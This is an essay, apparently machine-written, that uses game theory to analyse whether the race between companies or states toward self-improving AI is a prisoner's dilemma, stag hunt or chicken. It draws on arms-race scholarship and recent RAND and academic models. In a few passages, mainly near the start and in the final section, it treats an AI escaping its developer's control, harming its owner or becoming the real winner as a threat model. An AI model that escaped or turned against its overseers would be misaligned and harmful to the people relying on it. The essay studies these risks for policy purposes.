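# Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt or Chicken: Which Game Describes the Race to Self-Improving AI

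## How payoffs decide which game the rivals are playing

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and build more capable successors, which do the same in turn. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) traces the idea back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". The idea stayed speculative for half a century, but AI companies have now begun to pursue it. Many of the people involved are asking whether anyone should start the process at all, and under what conditions.

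A lead in this process might be decisive. In most industries, a firm that is six months ahead stays about six months ahead or loses ground as others copy it. But if each generation of AI shortens the work on the next, the lead can grow until the rival cannot match the leader's capabilities in research, commerce or war. Nobody has shown that this would happen. The process could stall after modest gains, or the follower could copy the leader's results. In either case, the follower would lose little by coming second.

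Loss of control means that an AI escapes its developer's control and harms both the developer and the rival, whereas the prize goes only to the winner. An AI system that breaks into computer networks on its own initiative would also break into networks beyond those of the company or country that built it. A developer who holds back can therefore lose the prize and still be harmed when the rival loses control of its AI.

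Rival developers, whether companies or states, face a choice in which each one's result depends on what the other does. Game theory is the study of such choices, and people who argue about a pause in AI development usually describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or chicken. Which game fits matters in practice because a pause can last in a stag hunt once each side expects the other to keep it, but fails in a prisoner's dilemma played once, even with that expectation.

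### Two moves and four payoffs

In the simplest model, two players each decide once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race toward self-improving AI or hold, which means not pursuing it. Game theorists label the payoffs T (temptation) for racing alone, R (reward) when both hold, P (punishment) when both race, and S (sucker) for holding while the rival races. In the matrix below, player A's payoff comes first in each cell.

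| | B holds | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | R, R | S, T |
| **A races** | T, S | P, P |

Each payoff is an expected value, so it already includes the risk. T is the value of winning alone times the chance that the winner keeps control, minus the harm from losing control times the chance of losing it. S includes no prize, and the player who holds is exposed both to a rival who has won and to an AI that nobody controls. P includes some chance of the prize for each side, along with the combined danger from two hurried projects. R depends on what the players do while they hold.

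The matrix also assumes that there are only two rivals and that they are alike. Cooperation is easiest with two. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, an essay on why states sometimes cooperate without a higher authority, Oye (1985) argues that cooperation gets harder as the number of players increases.

### Three comparisons and five games

Oye points out that in a game played only once, the order of the payoffs matters but the distances between them, in theory, do not. Four payoffs have twenty-four possible orders, but three comparisons are enough to sort them.

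If the rival holds, a player compares T, the payoff for winning alone, with R, the payoff for mutual restraint. If the rival races, the player compares P, the payoff for racing against a racer, with S, the payoff for yielding. These comparisons give the best reply to each of the rival's moves. If racing is the best reply to both, it is called a dominant move. The comparisons also determine the equilibria, the pairs of moves from which neither player gains by changing alone.

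A pause is stable if both players holding is an equilibrium, which depends only on how R compares with T. If R exceeds T, neither player gains by leaving a pause that the other is keeping, however bad P and S are. The comparison between P and S matters when a player doubts that the rival will hold. That doubt is a reason to race if P exceeds S, and a reason to hold if S exceeds P.

The remaining comparison, R against P, determines whether both players would be better off with mutual restraint than with mutual racing. Assume that each player, whatever its own move, would rather the rival held, or at least would not mind (R above S, and T no lower than P). Then R always exceeds P unless racing is dominant. If racing is dominant, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when R exceeds P and a deadlock when it does not.

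| Game | Order of payoffs | Equilibria | Is a pause stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Both race | No, though both prefer it to the race |
| Stag hunt | R > T ≥ P > S | Both hold; both race | Yes, as long as each expects the other to hold |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | One races and the other holds, either way round | No |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Both race | No, and neither player wants one |
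| Harmony | R > T and R > S > P | Both hold | Yes, whatever each expects |

Deadlock and harmony get little attention because their outcomes follow so directly from the payoffs. Oye gives the example of two superpowers that both prefer an arms race to arms control; they have nothing to negotiate about. His example of harmony is a government of pure free traders, which keeps its markets open whatever other countries do. (His test for harmony is stricter than the one in the table: a player must prefer holding alone to racing alone, S above T. A player can fall short of that and still have holding as its dominant move.)

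Wagner (1983) argued in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of the conflicts that scholars use them to explain. Oye draws from this the rule of thumb that an analyst who sees conflict should consider deadlock before asking why the parties missed a common interest. The existence of an AI race is therefore weak evidence for a prisoner's dilemma. The developers may believe that the danger is small and that racing is to their advantage, in which case they are in a deadlock and a treaty offers them nothing they want.

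### The prisoners, the hunters and the drivers

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at RAND, an American research institute, and the mathematician Albert Tucker added the story. The police can convict two suspects only of a minor offence unless one of them talks. If one talks and the other stays silent, the one who talks goes free and the other gets a very heavy sentence. If both talk, both get a moderate sentence. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare scores the outcomes from 4 for a player's best to 1 for the worst. In the AI race, staying silent corresponds to holding, and talking corresponds to racing.

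| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding. So A does better by racing either way. B reasons the same way, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. Better information about the rival's intentions doesn't lead to a pause, since A would race even if it knew B would hold. A pause requires a change in the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing or the possibility that the rival will retaliate later.

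The stag hunt comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters surround a stag and will all eat well if everyone stays in place, but if one runs after a passing rabbit, he eats a little and the others go hungry.

| Stag hunt | B holds | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A's best move depends on what A expects the rival to do. If the rival holds, A's payoff is 4 from holding and 3 from racing. If the rival races, A's payoff is 1 from holding and 2 from racing. Both holding and both racing are therefore equilibria. Both players prefer the first, but they may end up in the second simply because each doubts that the other will hold. According to Oye, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz used the stag hunt parable to show that states cannot realise their common interests under anarchy, whereas Rousseau had told it to show that people could cooperate,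 if only while a passing need lasted. Waltz's reading fits the equilibrium in which both race, and Rousseau's fits the one in which both hold.

In chicken, two drivers speed toward each other, and the one who swerves loses face. According to *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* (O'Neill, 1990), the philosopher Bertrand Russell used this teenage dare in 1957 as an analogy for the nuclear arms race, and the game theorist Anatol Rapoport defined it as a payoff matrix in 1965.

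| Chicken | B holds | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Chicken differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in that P, the payoff when both sides race, and S, the payoff for holding back while the rival races, have swapped ranks. P is now the worst outcome, so a player who is sure the rival will race does better to hold back. Mutual restraint is still unstable, because a player who is sure the rival will hold back does better to race. In each of the two equilibria, one side races and gets the prize while the other holds back, and the payoffs don't determine which side gets it.

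If the players can also choose at random, there is a third equilibrium. If the ranks are treated as quantities and B holds with probability h, racing gives A an average payoff of 4h + 1(1 − h), and holding gives 3h + 2(1 − h). The two are equal at h = ½. If both players race half the time, they collide in one game out of four. Each would rather commit irrevocably to racing beforehand, as a driver might by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, warns that AI systems or the people overseeing them could rush into such commitments for the same reason. If both players commit, neither can back out, and both get their worst payoff.

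### What the games did for the study of arms races

Political scientists applied these games to arms races between states long before anyone applied them to AI. Glenn Snyder's 1971 article "'Prisoner's Dilemma' and 'Chicken' Models in International Politics" modelled the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma and the crisis, in which each side tries to make the other back down, as chicken. The article grew out of close work on actual crises. The archive record of *The Deterrence Project* lists the article's typescript as the first working paper of a research centre that also produced in-depth case studies of thirteen crises. In the arms race, as in the matrix, both states would be better off if both disarmed, but neither wants to disarm while the other builds, so both build.

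Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, asked how states that want only to keep what they have can still end up in such a race. In the security dilemma he described, many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that size threatened every country with a coast, trade or colonies. A state can therefore set off an arms race without wanting to conquer anyone.

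Jervis began with the stag hunt, taking the stag to represent disarmament. Every state prefers mutual disarmament to any other outcome, yet each may arm because another state might misunderstand the situation, give in to temptation, or distrust a third party. Voicing this suspicion gives the other side more reason to expect defection and to defect first. In the prisoner's dilemma, he wrote, the players have offensive as well as defensive incentives to defect. These incentives match the first two payoff comparisons. The offensive incentive is the wish to win alone, which a player has when T is greater than R. The defensive incentive is the fear of facing a racer unarmed, which a player has when P is greater than S. A player with both incentives is in a prisoner's dilemma (or a deadlock), a player with only the defensive one is in a stag hunt, and a player with only the offensive one is in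 chicken.

Two developers who each say they race only because the other does are claiming to be in a stag hunt. The claim is true only if each would stop if the other did. We can't tell from their racing whether they would, because players in a prisoner's dilemma race too.

Jervis found four changes to the payoffs that make cooperation more likely: larger gains from mutual restraint, a smaller loss for a state that shows restraint while the other arms, smaller gains from exploiting the other, and greater harm to both if both arm. The last change helps only up to a point. If mutual arming becomes the worst outcome for both, the game turns into chicken, and each side may exploit the other's fear of disaster.

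He gave most weight to S, the payoff for being exploited. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other does. His example is the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country's margin of safety was so wide that a Soviet lead would not endanger it. Supporters replied, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." The two camps disagreed about how bad S would be. The dispute over self-improving AI is largely about the same payoff, since it concerns whether a developer who starts late could catch up or at least defend itself, or whether a few months' delay would be irreversible.

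In a footnote, Jervis describes a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum considered what would follow if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone, and if both built, and it concluded that Britain should build. It never considered the possibility that neither would build, an omission that Jervis says strongly biased the analysis. In the terms used here, the memorandum included T, S and P but left out R. The familiar argument that "if we do not build it, they will" also leaves out R, which is the outcome a pause is supposed to bring about. The argument compares only P with S, which may be the right comparison for a player who is certain that the rival will race.

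These matrices did not guide the superpowers through the Cold War, so that history is not evidence that they work in practice. O'Neill calls it a myth that game theory shaped nuclear strategy. By his account, strategists had settled their main doctrines by other means before more than a very few writers had built serious game models of strategy between states, and most such models date from the second half of the 1960s or later. Jervis's use of the games shows a more modest benefit, because a writer who uses them has to put a value on every outcome, including the inconvenient one.

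### Two meanings of "hold"

Restraint with a weapon means that nobody builds it. With self-improving AI the meaning is less clear, because the rivals also want the thing they fear. "Hold" can mean that nobody builds, in which case nobody gets the prize and R is the present state of affairs, which Conitzer, for instance, sets at zero for both players. It can also mean that both build more slowly and safely, in which case the prize still arrives, later and at lower risk, and R includes a large part of it. Authors do not always say which meaning they intend, and the choice can decide which game the rivals are playing.

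An invented example makes the difference concrete. Let the prize be worth 100 to a sole winner, let losing to a rival cost 50, and let loss of control cost each side 100. One developer racing alone has a 40 per cent chance of losing control. If both race, the chance that control fails is 60 per cent, and otherwise each is equally likely to win. Then:

- T = 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20
- S = 0.6 × (−50) − 0.4 × 100 = −70
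- P = 0.4 × (½ × 100 − ½ × 50) − 0.6 × 100 = −50

These three numbers stay fixed below. Only R changes with the meaning of "hold", assuming that careful building carries a 10 per cent chance of loss of control.

| What both players do when they hold | R | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Both build carefully and split the prize | 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = 35 | Stag hunt |
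| Both build carefully and the winner takes all | 0.9 × 25 − 0.1 × 100 = 12.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |

If nobody builds during the pause, each player would leave it for the payoff of 20 from racing alone. If the players build carefully and share the prize, the pause has a payoff of 35 and nobody has a reason to leave it. In the last row, the players build just as carefully but compete for the whole prize, and they are again tempted to race. In this example, caution makes the pause stable only if the rivals also agree to share.

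Delay also makes the pause less attractive. If careful building takes so long that the shared prize loses more than a third of its value, R falls below 20 and the stag hunt turns back into a prisoner's dilemma. A player who expects to be out of business or out of office before the slow project finishes will discount the prize by at least that much.

The meaning of "hold" also matters when the risk is low. If the chance of losing control falls to 5 per cent with one racer and 10 per cent with two, T becomes 90, P becomes 12.5 and S becomes −52.5. If holding means that nobody builds, R is 0 and the game is a deadlock, in which both players prefer racing to holding together. If it means that both build carefully, at a 2 per cent risk, and split the prize, R is 47 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would rather go slowly together than both race. People who dismiss a pause because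 it would throw away the benefits of AI have the first meaning in mind, and their objection is much weaker against the second.

To keep the comparison simple, the example ignores the fact that a developer who holds by building carefully is still in the running. A rival who races against it gains a smaller lead than over a developer who has stopped altogether, which would probably lower T and raise S. A lower T makes a pause easier to keep, and a higher S makes yielding less painful. If S rises above P, a player who fears that the rival is racing no longer has a reason to race in reply.

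But the second meaning makes a breach harder to recognise. Any building breaks a pause in which nobody is supposed to build, whereas if holding means building carefully, the line between holding and racing is a matter of degree, and the players may draw it in different places. In the stories of the prisoners, the hunters and the drivers, nobody can mistake one move for the other. Oye notes that states often lack this clarity, and gives the example of détente, the easing of tension between the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1970s. Both had agreed to it, but they held markedly different views of what would count as defecting from it.

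## When winning alone beats mutual restraint

Supporters of racing usually accept that advanced AI is dangerous. They race, or want their country to race, because they believe that winning alone would be better than a shared pause (T above R) and that standing aside while a rival raced would be worse than racing against it (P above S). If both beliefs are right, racing is the dominant move. Most published work concerns the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work of human minds on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. AI research is one of those tasks, so an AGI could start recursive self-improvement.

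### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the case in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a forecast of the next decade of AI that has reportedly influenced policy circles in the United States. "Superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage," he wrote. He added that China was still in contention and that the survival of the free world was at stake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, quote him as the clearest statement of a view they reject, and they trace that view to four assumptions:

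- AGI is feasible soon.
- Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not will have a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to dominate the world.
- A country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
- Some rival is already racing or is likely to start.

The second assumption raises T and the third lowers S. Under the fourth, the rival is sure to race, so a country need only compare P and S.

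Self-improvement is the main reason to expect a decisive advantage, since it could turn a small lead into a large one. According to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the policy institute IAPS, the leader could then interfere with its adversaries' AI projects while building an economic, industrial and eventually military advantage.

Supporters of racing also have reasons to think a pause would add little safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report the argument that alignment research, the work of making AI systems act as their developers intend, needs advanced systems to study and to use as assistants. If so, slowing AI development would slow alignment research too. It would also delay AI's medical and economic benefits. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) adds that defeat by a more capable opponent is an immediate risk, whereas the risk from misaligned AI is further off.

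Governments have taken up the argument. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called winning the race imperative. Sarah Kreps, in a paper summarised in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), discusses how faster AGI development could make relations between the powers more stable. If it does, P would be higher than most models assume.

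Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give this worldview the payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0 for T, R, P and S, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Nuclear weapons may have posed the same dilemma. In an example from the essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, building them lowers a side's payoff by 1 and a sole owner can take 2 from its opponent, which puts T, R, P and S at 1, 0, −1 and −2. But an AI might turn on its owner, unlike a bomb in storage, so a model of the AI race also needs to include harm to the racer.

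### RAND's one-shot model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), includes such a cost. In its model, two countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace (holding) and an accelerated pace that gives less attention to reducing risk (racing). Exactly one country develops AGI and receives A, the first-mover payoff. The other receives B, the value of adopting AGI once someone else has built it.

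If both countries move at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the slower country still wins with probability x, which lies between 0 and ½. And if either country races, both pay a cost c when AGI arrives. It covers uncontrolled AI, misuse by people building weapons, and instability between great powers. The four expected payoffs are:

- T = (1 − x)A + xB − c
- R = ½A + ½B
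- P = ½A + ½B − c
- S = xA + (1 − x)B − c

Subtracting R from T gives (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c. The first bracket is the extra chance of winning that a country gains by racing while the other holds. The second is how much better it is to come first than second. If their product exceeds c, T exceeds R and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, the game is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

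Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25. The product is 0.25 × (10 − 2) = 2, so the game changes when c passes 2.

| Shared cost | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| c = 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | Stag hunt |

In the first row, a country gains 1 by racing even if it is certain its rival will hold. But when both race, each has the same even chance of winning as when both hold, and each loses c. P therefore always equals R minus c.

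The cost c is an expected value, so it can represent a small chance of a very large loss. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 for each country, then c = 1 means that racing adds one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe, and the game changes when the added risk reaches two percentage points. Someone who expects AGI to lead to world domination would set A much higher. With A at 40, the product rises to 9.5, and the country would race alone at an added risk of up to 9.5 percentage points.

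Fear of losing has the same effect as ambition, because the formula depends only on the gap between A and B. Abraham and colleagues assume that B is positive, so that even the loser gains something from AGI. A government that expects to be conquered if it loses would disagree. If B is −20 and A is still 10, the product is 7.5. Two governments that want only to avoid defeat can end up in a prisoner's dilemma.

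The model cannot produce chicken as long as c is positive. Chicken requires S to exceed P, so that a country facing a racer would rather hold than race. In the model, P − S equals (0.5 − x)(A − B), which does not depend on c. One racing country already exposes both to the full danger, so its rival cannot reduce the danger by holding and only lowers its own chance of winning.

The appendix to the RAND report gives two conditions under which chicken could arise. The slower country must be the likelier winner (x above ½), and either second place must be worth more than first (B above A) or c must be negative. Only the version with negative c works. If x is above ½ and B is above A, the two reversals cancel and P stays above S. If just one of them holds, S exceeds P, but T can exceed R only when c is negative. A negative c would mean that haste makes the world safer, which Abraham and colleagues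 consider implausible. They also acknowledge that the game would change if a second racer added to the danger, but their model assumes that a second racer adds none.

### Sabotage as the dominant move

In the RAND model, the most hostile thing either rival does is race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, gives the United States and China the option to sabotage each other. In Root's one-shot game, mutual cooperation produces the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for each country to sabotage the other. This is again a prisoner's dilemma, with sabotage in place of racing.

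Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might yield, repeated play, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition strengthens the incentives to compete. Root claims that conditions for cooperation could appear, but only once the model includes cumulative dangers such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation. In both RAND studies, a large prize pushes the countries toward conflict, though a large shared danger can offset this.

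Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using sabotage as a deterrent, in a regime they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If a state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage it preventively, and the prospect of this would deter the bid. The proposal works only if sabotage depends on what the target does. In Root's one-shot equilibrium, each country sabotages the other regardless, so neither gains protection by holding back.

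### When neither side wants a pause

A country that rejects a pause may be in a prisoner's dilemma or in a deadlock. One way to tell is to ask whether it would accept a pause that someone could reliably enforce on both sides. A country in a prisoner's dilemma would accept because it prefers mutual restraint (R) to a mutual race (P), while a country in a deadlock would refuse because it prefers the race.

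Anyone who thinks the danger is small will naturally see the race as Deadlock. That game hardly appears in the RAND report, where mutual racing beats mutual restraint only if c is negative. In that model, holding means building more carefully, so the countries give up none of the prize if both hold.

Suppose instead that holding means nobody builds. R is then the value of going without AGI, set here at 0, while A stays at 10 and B at 2. A country that races against one building nothing is certain to win, so x is 0. T is therefore 10 − c, P is 6 − c, and S is 2 − c.

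| Shared cost | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 3 | 7 | 0 | 3 | −1 | Deadlock |
| c = 8 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| c = 12 | −2 | 0 | −6 | −10 | Stag hunt |

A cost of 3 gave a stag hunt when both countries could hold by building carefully, but here it gives a deadlock. A government could therefore consistently welcome a joint slowdown and refuse a ban without changing its estimate of the danger. The ban becomes attractive to both countries only when the cost, c, exceeds 6, and stable only when c exceeds 10.

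Rivalry can also produce a deadlock. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes a security contest in which each country's payoff is its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ (psi) measures how much the rival's strength hurts. Safety work slows capability growth, so each country does better by cutting safety work, whatever the other does. The paper calls the result a prisoner's dilemma, but by the payoff formula alone, that is true only if ψ is greater than 1. If both countries add one unit of capability, each one's payoff changes by 1 − ψ, which is a loss if ψ is 2 and a gain if ψ is 0.5. When both gain, the game is a deadlock. The formula has no term for accidents, so the harm from neglected safety has to be added separately.

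In a deadlock, inspectors or penalties could help only after an advocate of a pause persuades both governments that c is larger than they think, or offers a form of restraint that lets them keep more of the prize.

### Is the prize overestimated?

For the sake of argument, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept much of the case for racing, then revise its payoffs in three steps. They stress that only the order of the payoffs matters.

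| Revision | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| A mutual race is more dangerous | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Winning alone is worth less | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Borderline |
| Cooperation has benefits of its own | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Stag hunt |

The first revision lowers P, the payoff when both sides race, from 2 to 1 to reflect the danger of racing. Alignment, they argue, would remove only one of several catastrophic risks. A developer with a perfectly obedient AI could still misuse it, and a country that feared domination might start a preventive war. Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If it doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long with each generation of AI before the next replaces it. The lower payoff means a race ends worse for both sides, but racing remains dominant,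 so neither side gains a reason to pause.

The second revision lowers T. A decisive advantage may require a long lead, because an AI one step ahead of the rival's might gain its owner very little. Long leads are hard to keep. A rival can steal the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at around level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only the top level stops the best-resourced state attackers. Rivals can also train their own systems on a leading model's answers, or attack the leader's data centres. Military power also takes time to build, since it depends partly on manufacturing many weapons.

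In the RAND model, these arguments mean a higher x if a follower can catch up and a smaller A if a leader cannot dominate. A modest change in beliefs about how much speed helps can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In the example with c = 1, raising x from 0.25 to 0.4 lowers T from 7 to 5.8, just below R at 6.

In the table of revisions, however, the second step leaves T and R equal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer dominant, which is true of strict dominance. But racing still does as well as holding against a rival who holds, and better against one who races, so a cautious government would race. The third revision raises R to 5, on the ground that rivals who cooperate can develop safety techniques together, guard against misuse and reduce the risk of war. That makes the game a stag hunt, and would have done so even if T had stayed at 4. So their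 conclusion depends less on the size of the prize than on whether cooperation would bring those gains, which they argue for but do not measure.

### Does racing provoke racing?

The other objection is to the assumption that a rival will race anyway. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think an AGI race was under way. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between laboratories and countries, and many leading models had openly available weights. They also cited the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither public rhetoric nor evidence about investment supported the belief that China was racing to AGI. A country that raced because it feared a rival would do so could therefore cause that rival to start racing.

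Let q be the chance that the rival notices and joins in soon enough to turn a solo race into a mutual one. With RAND's payoffs at c = 1, racing against a rival who would otherwise hold is worth 7 with probability 1 − q and 5 with probability q, or 7 − 2q on average. That is less than R, the payoff from mutual restraint, when q is above one half. This calculation departs from the one-shot game, in which neither country sees the other's move in time to respond, but real countries can often see a large data centre being built.

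*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* replies that if automated research quickly turns a small lead into a large one, the rival may respond too late, and q will be low however angry the response. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such a fast process would also make it more likely that no human controlled the result.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers a more fundamental reply. It argues that because a catastrophe from misaligned AGI would strike winner and loser alike, the risk cancels out when a player weighs moving first against being pre-empted. Players therefore ignore the danger, however large, when deciding whether to race. If this is right, better evidence of the danger will not slow anyone down. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* finds a related pattern among firms. Above a critical market size, they race even though achieving AGI would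 leave them worse off on average.

The cancellation applies to only one of the two comparisons. In the RAND model, c also cancels out of the difference between P and S, because the rival is racing and the danger exists either way. It remains in the difference between T and R, because two countries that both hold avoid the danger. The reply therefore has force for a government convinced that someone will build AGI recklessly, but much less for one that thinks both sides might hold. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race against a rival who is certain to race, and they think such certainty is unrealistic.

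### What would make a pause hold

Even if both governments sincerely promise not to race, racing remains the dominant strategy. With RAND's payoffs at c = 1, each government gets 7 if it breaks an agreement that the other keeps, and 6 if both keep it.

The most direct way to change those payoffs is to penalize racing. If the penalty exceeds 1, T falls below 6 and the game becomes a stag hunt. If it exceeds 2 and still applies when both countries race, P also falls below S, and holding becomes the dominant move. The smaller penalty protects a pause only while each side trusts the other, but the larger one works without trust. Both figures assume that violations are always detected. If inspectors catch four violations in five, the penalties must exceed 1.25 and 2.5 to have the same effect.

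Finding someone to impose the penalty is harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention severe economic sanctions as a starting point but concede that there are few concrete proposals. Sanctions would have to hurt before the race was over, since a country with a decisive advantage could ignore them. The sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues envisage would act sooner. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, objects that the threat of sabotage is not credible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that attacks on data centres would not stop progress in algorithms and chips, and that a strike on the wrong target could lead to nuclear escalation.

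Inspection can help even without a formal penalty, because it raises q, the chance that the rival responds in time. If q rises above one half, breaking the pause is no longer worthwhile in this example. An inspection that finds the project after its lead is decisive achieves nothing. Abraham and colleagues also value verification for the reassurance it gives, since in every game they analyse a country will want to race if it believes its rival will, but reassurance is enough only if the game is already a stag hunt.

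The countries could also shrink the prize by agreeing to share it. Suppose the winner gives 3 of its 10 to the loser, so that A is 7 and B is 5. The total and R stay the same, but T falls from 7 to 5.5, so no country gains by leaving the pause. But the winner would have to share after it has won, when a decisive advantage would leave nobody able to force it to.

Sharing during development avoids some of that difficulty. Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, proposes that developers pool their model weights and checkpoints (saved versions of a model still in training), which would reduce the advantage of going alone. A developer would lose some access to the pool for a minor breach of the rules and all access for a major one.

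Young assumes, without proving it, that AGI development is a prisoner's dilemma. The paper sketches a proof that, under certain conditions, cooperation can be an equilibrium when the game is repeated. This result is weaker than the paper's claim that its scheme makes cooperation the dominant strategy, and closer to its other claim, that the scheme turns the dilemma into a coordination game. Young also acknowledges that audits cannot rule out every form of concealment. A laboratory could train a compact model below the detection threshold during the pause and scale it up rapidly afterwards. If its lead then became decisive, excluding it from the pool would come too late to matter.

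## When an uncontrollable AI leaves no winner

A developer that beats its rival but loses control of its AI gains nothing from winning. The more likely or more harmful that outcome is, the lower the payoff for racing alone (T). Once T falls below the payoff when both sides hold back (R), the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. The RAND model treats the danger as a single shared penalty. If we split that penalty into the probability of losing control and the harm it would do, we can calculate how likely loss of control must be for a pause to be stable, and how much each side must then trust the other.

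### From arms race to suicide race

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, compared three races. In an ordinary arms race, a side loses 1 point by building weapons and takes 10 from the other side if it builds alone. In the "suicide race", if either side builds, it destroys everything, so both sides lose 10 points and each side that built loses 1 more. In the "safety-or-suicide race", building leads to destruction half the time and to an ordinary arms race otherwise.

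| Race | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 9 | 0 | −1 | −10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Safety-or-suicide race | −1 | 0 | −6 | −10 | Stag hunt |
| Suicide race | −11 | 0 | −11 | −10 | Harmony |

In the suicide race, holding back is the dominant strategy, so a pause would not need a treaty. Grace compares racing in this case to eating sand, which nearly everyone avoids without an agreement because hardly anyone benefits from it.

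With the same figures, if building leads to destruction with probability p, then T is 9 − 20p, P is −1 − 10p, and S stays at −10. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when p passes 45 per cent, and to harmony when p passes 90 per cent. These thresholds are high because destruction reduces a player's payoff by 10, the same as defeat. Grace made up the figures for illustration and expected the real boundaries to be different.

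In *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, an essay for *Time*, Grace (2023) argues that one side can win an ordinary arms race by pulling ahead, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself.

Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that people can race even when their incentives don't reward it. This answers the common objection that AI developers plainly are racing. Several cities might each rush to drag a wooden horse through their own gates before an enemy does the same, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. Seeing other cities pull gives a city no reason to want the biggest horse in its own square. Developers cite the race to justify putting other people at risk and to dismiss coordination as hopeless, but both arguments require racing to be in the developers' interest.

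### Does the case for racing defeat itself?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the case for the United States racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. People who favor this race believe that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. The paper doesn't defend these beliefs, but argues that anyone who holds them should expect a race to be disastrous, even for the leader.

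If AI can give its owner a decisive military advantage, losing control of it is more dangerous, because a system that can defeat every other military could also defeat its owner's. Loss of control is also more likely, because a decisive advantage probably requires very rapid progress, perhaps through recursive self-improvement. If AI improved gradually, rivals could keep up or intervene. Methods that control one generation of AI may fail on a far more capable one, and rapid progress leaves little time to invent new ones. A race also draws researchers away from control and toward capability.

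If superintelligence could disable a nuclear deterrent, a nuclear-armed rival would see the leader's project as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centres before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman think a state could avoid this risk only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or thought they might win. Rivals who did not understand the stakes would not be racing, so there would be no race. Hiding so large a project would be very hard, and rivals with a good chance of winning would leave the leader no time to make its system safe.

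Even a controlled superintelligence could endanger the country that built it. The few people controlling it would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as well, which would make a coup far easier. This lowers the value of winning for a government that races in order to protect liberal democracy.

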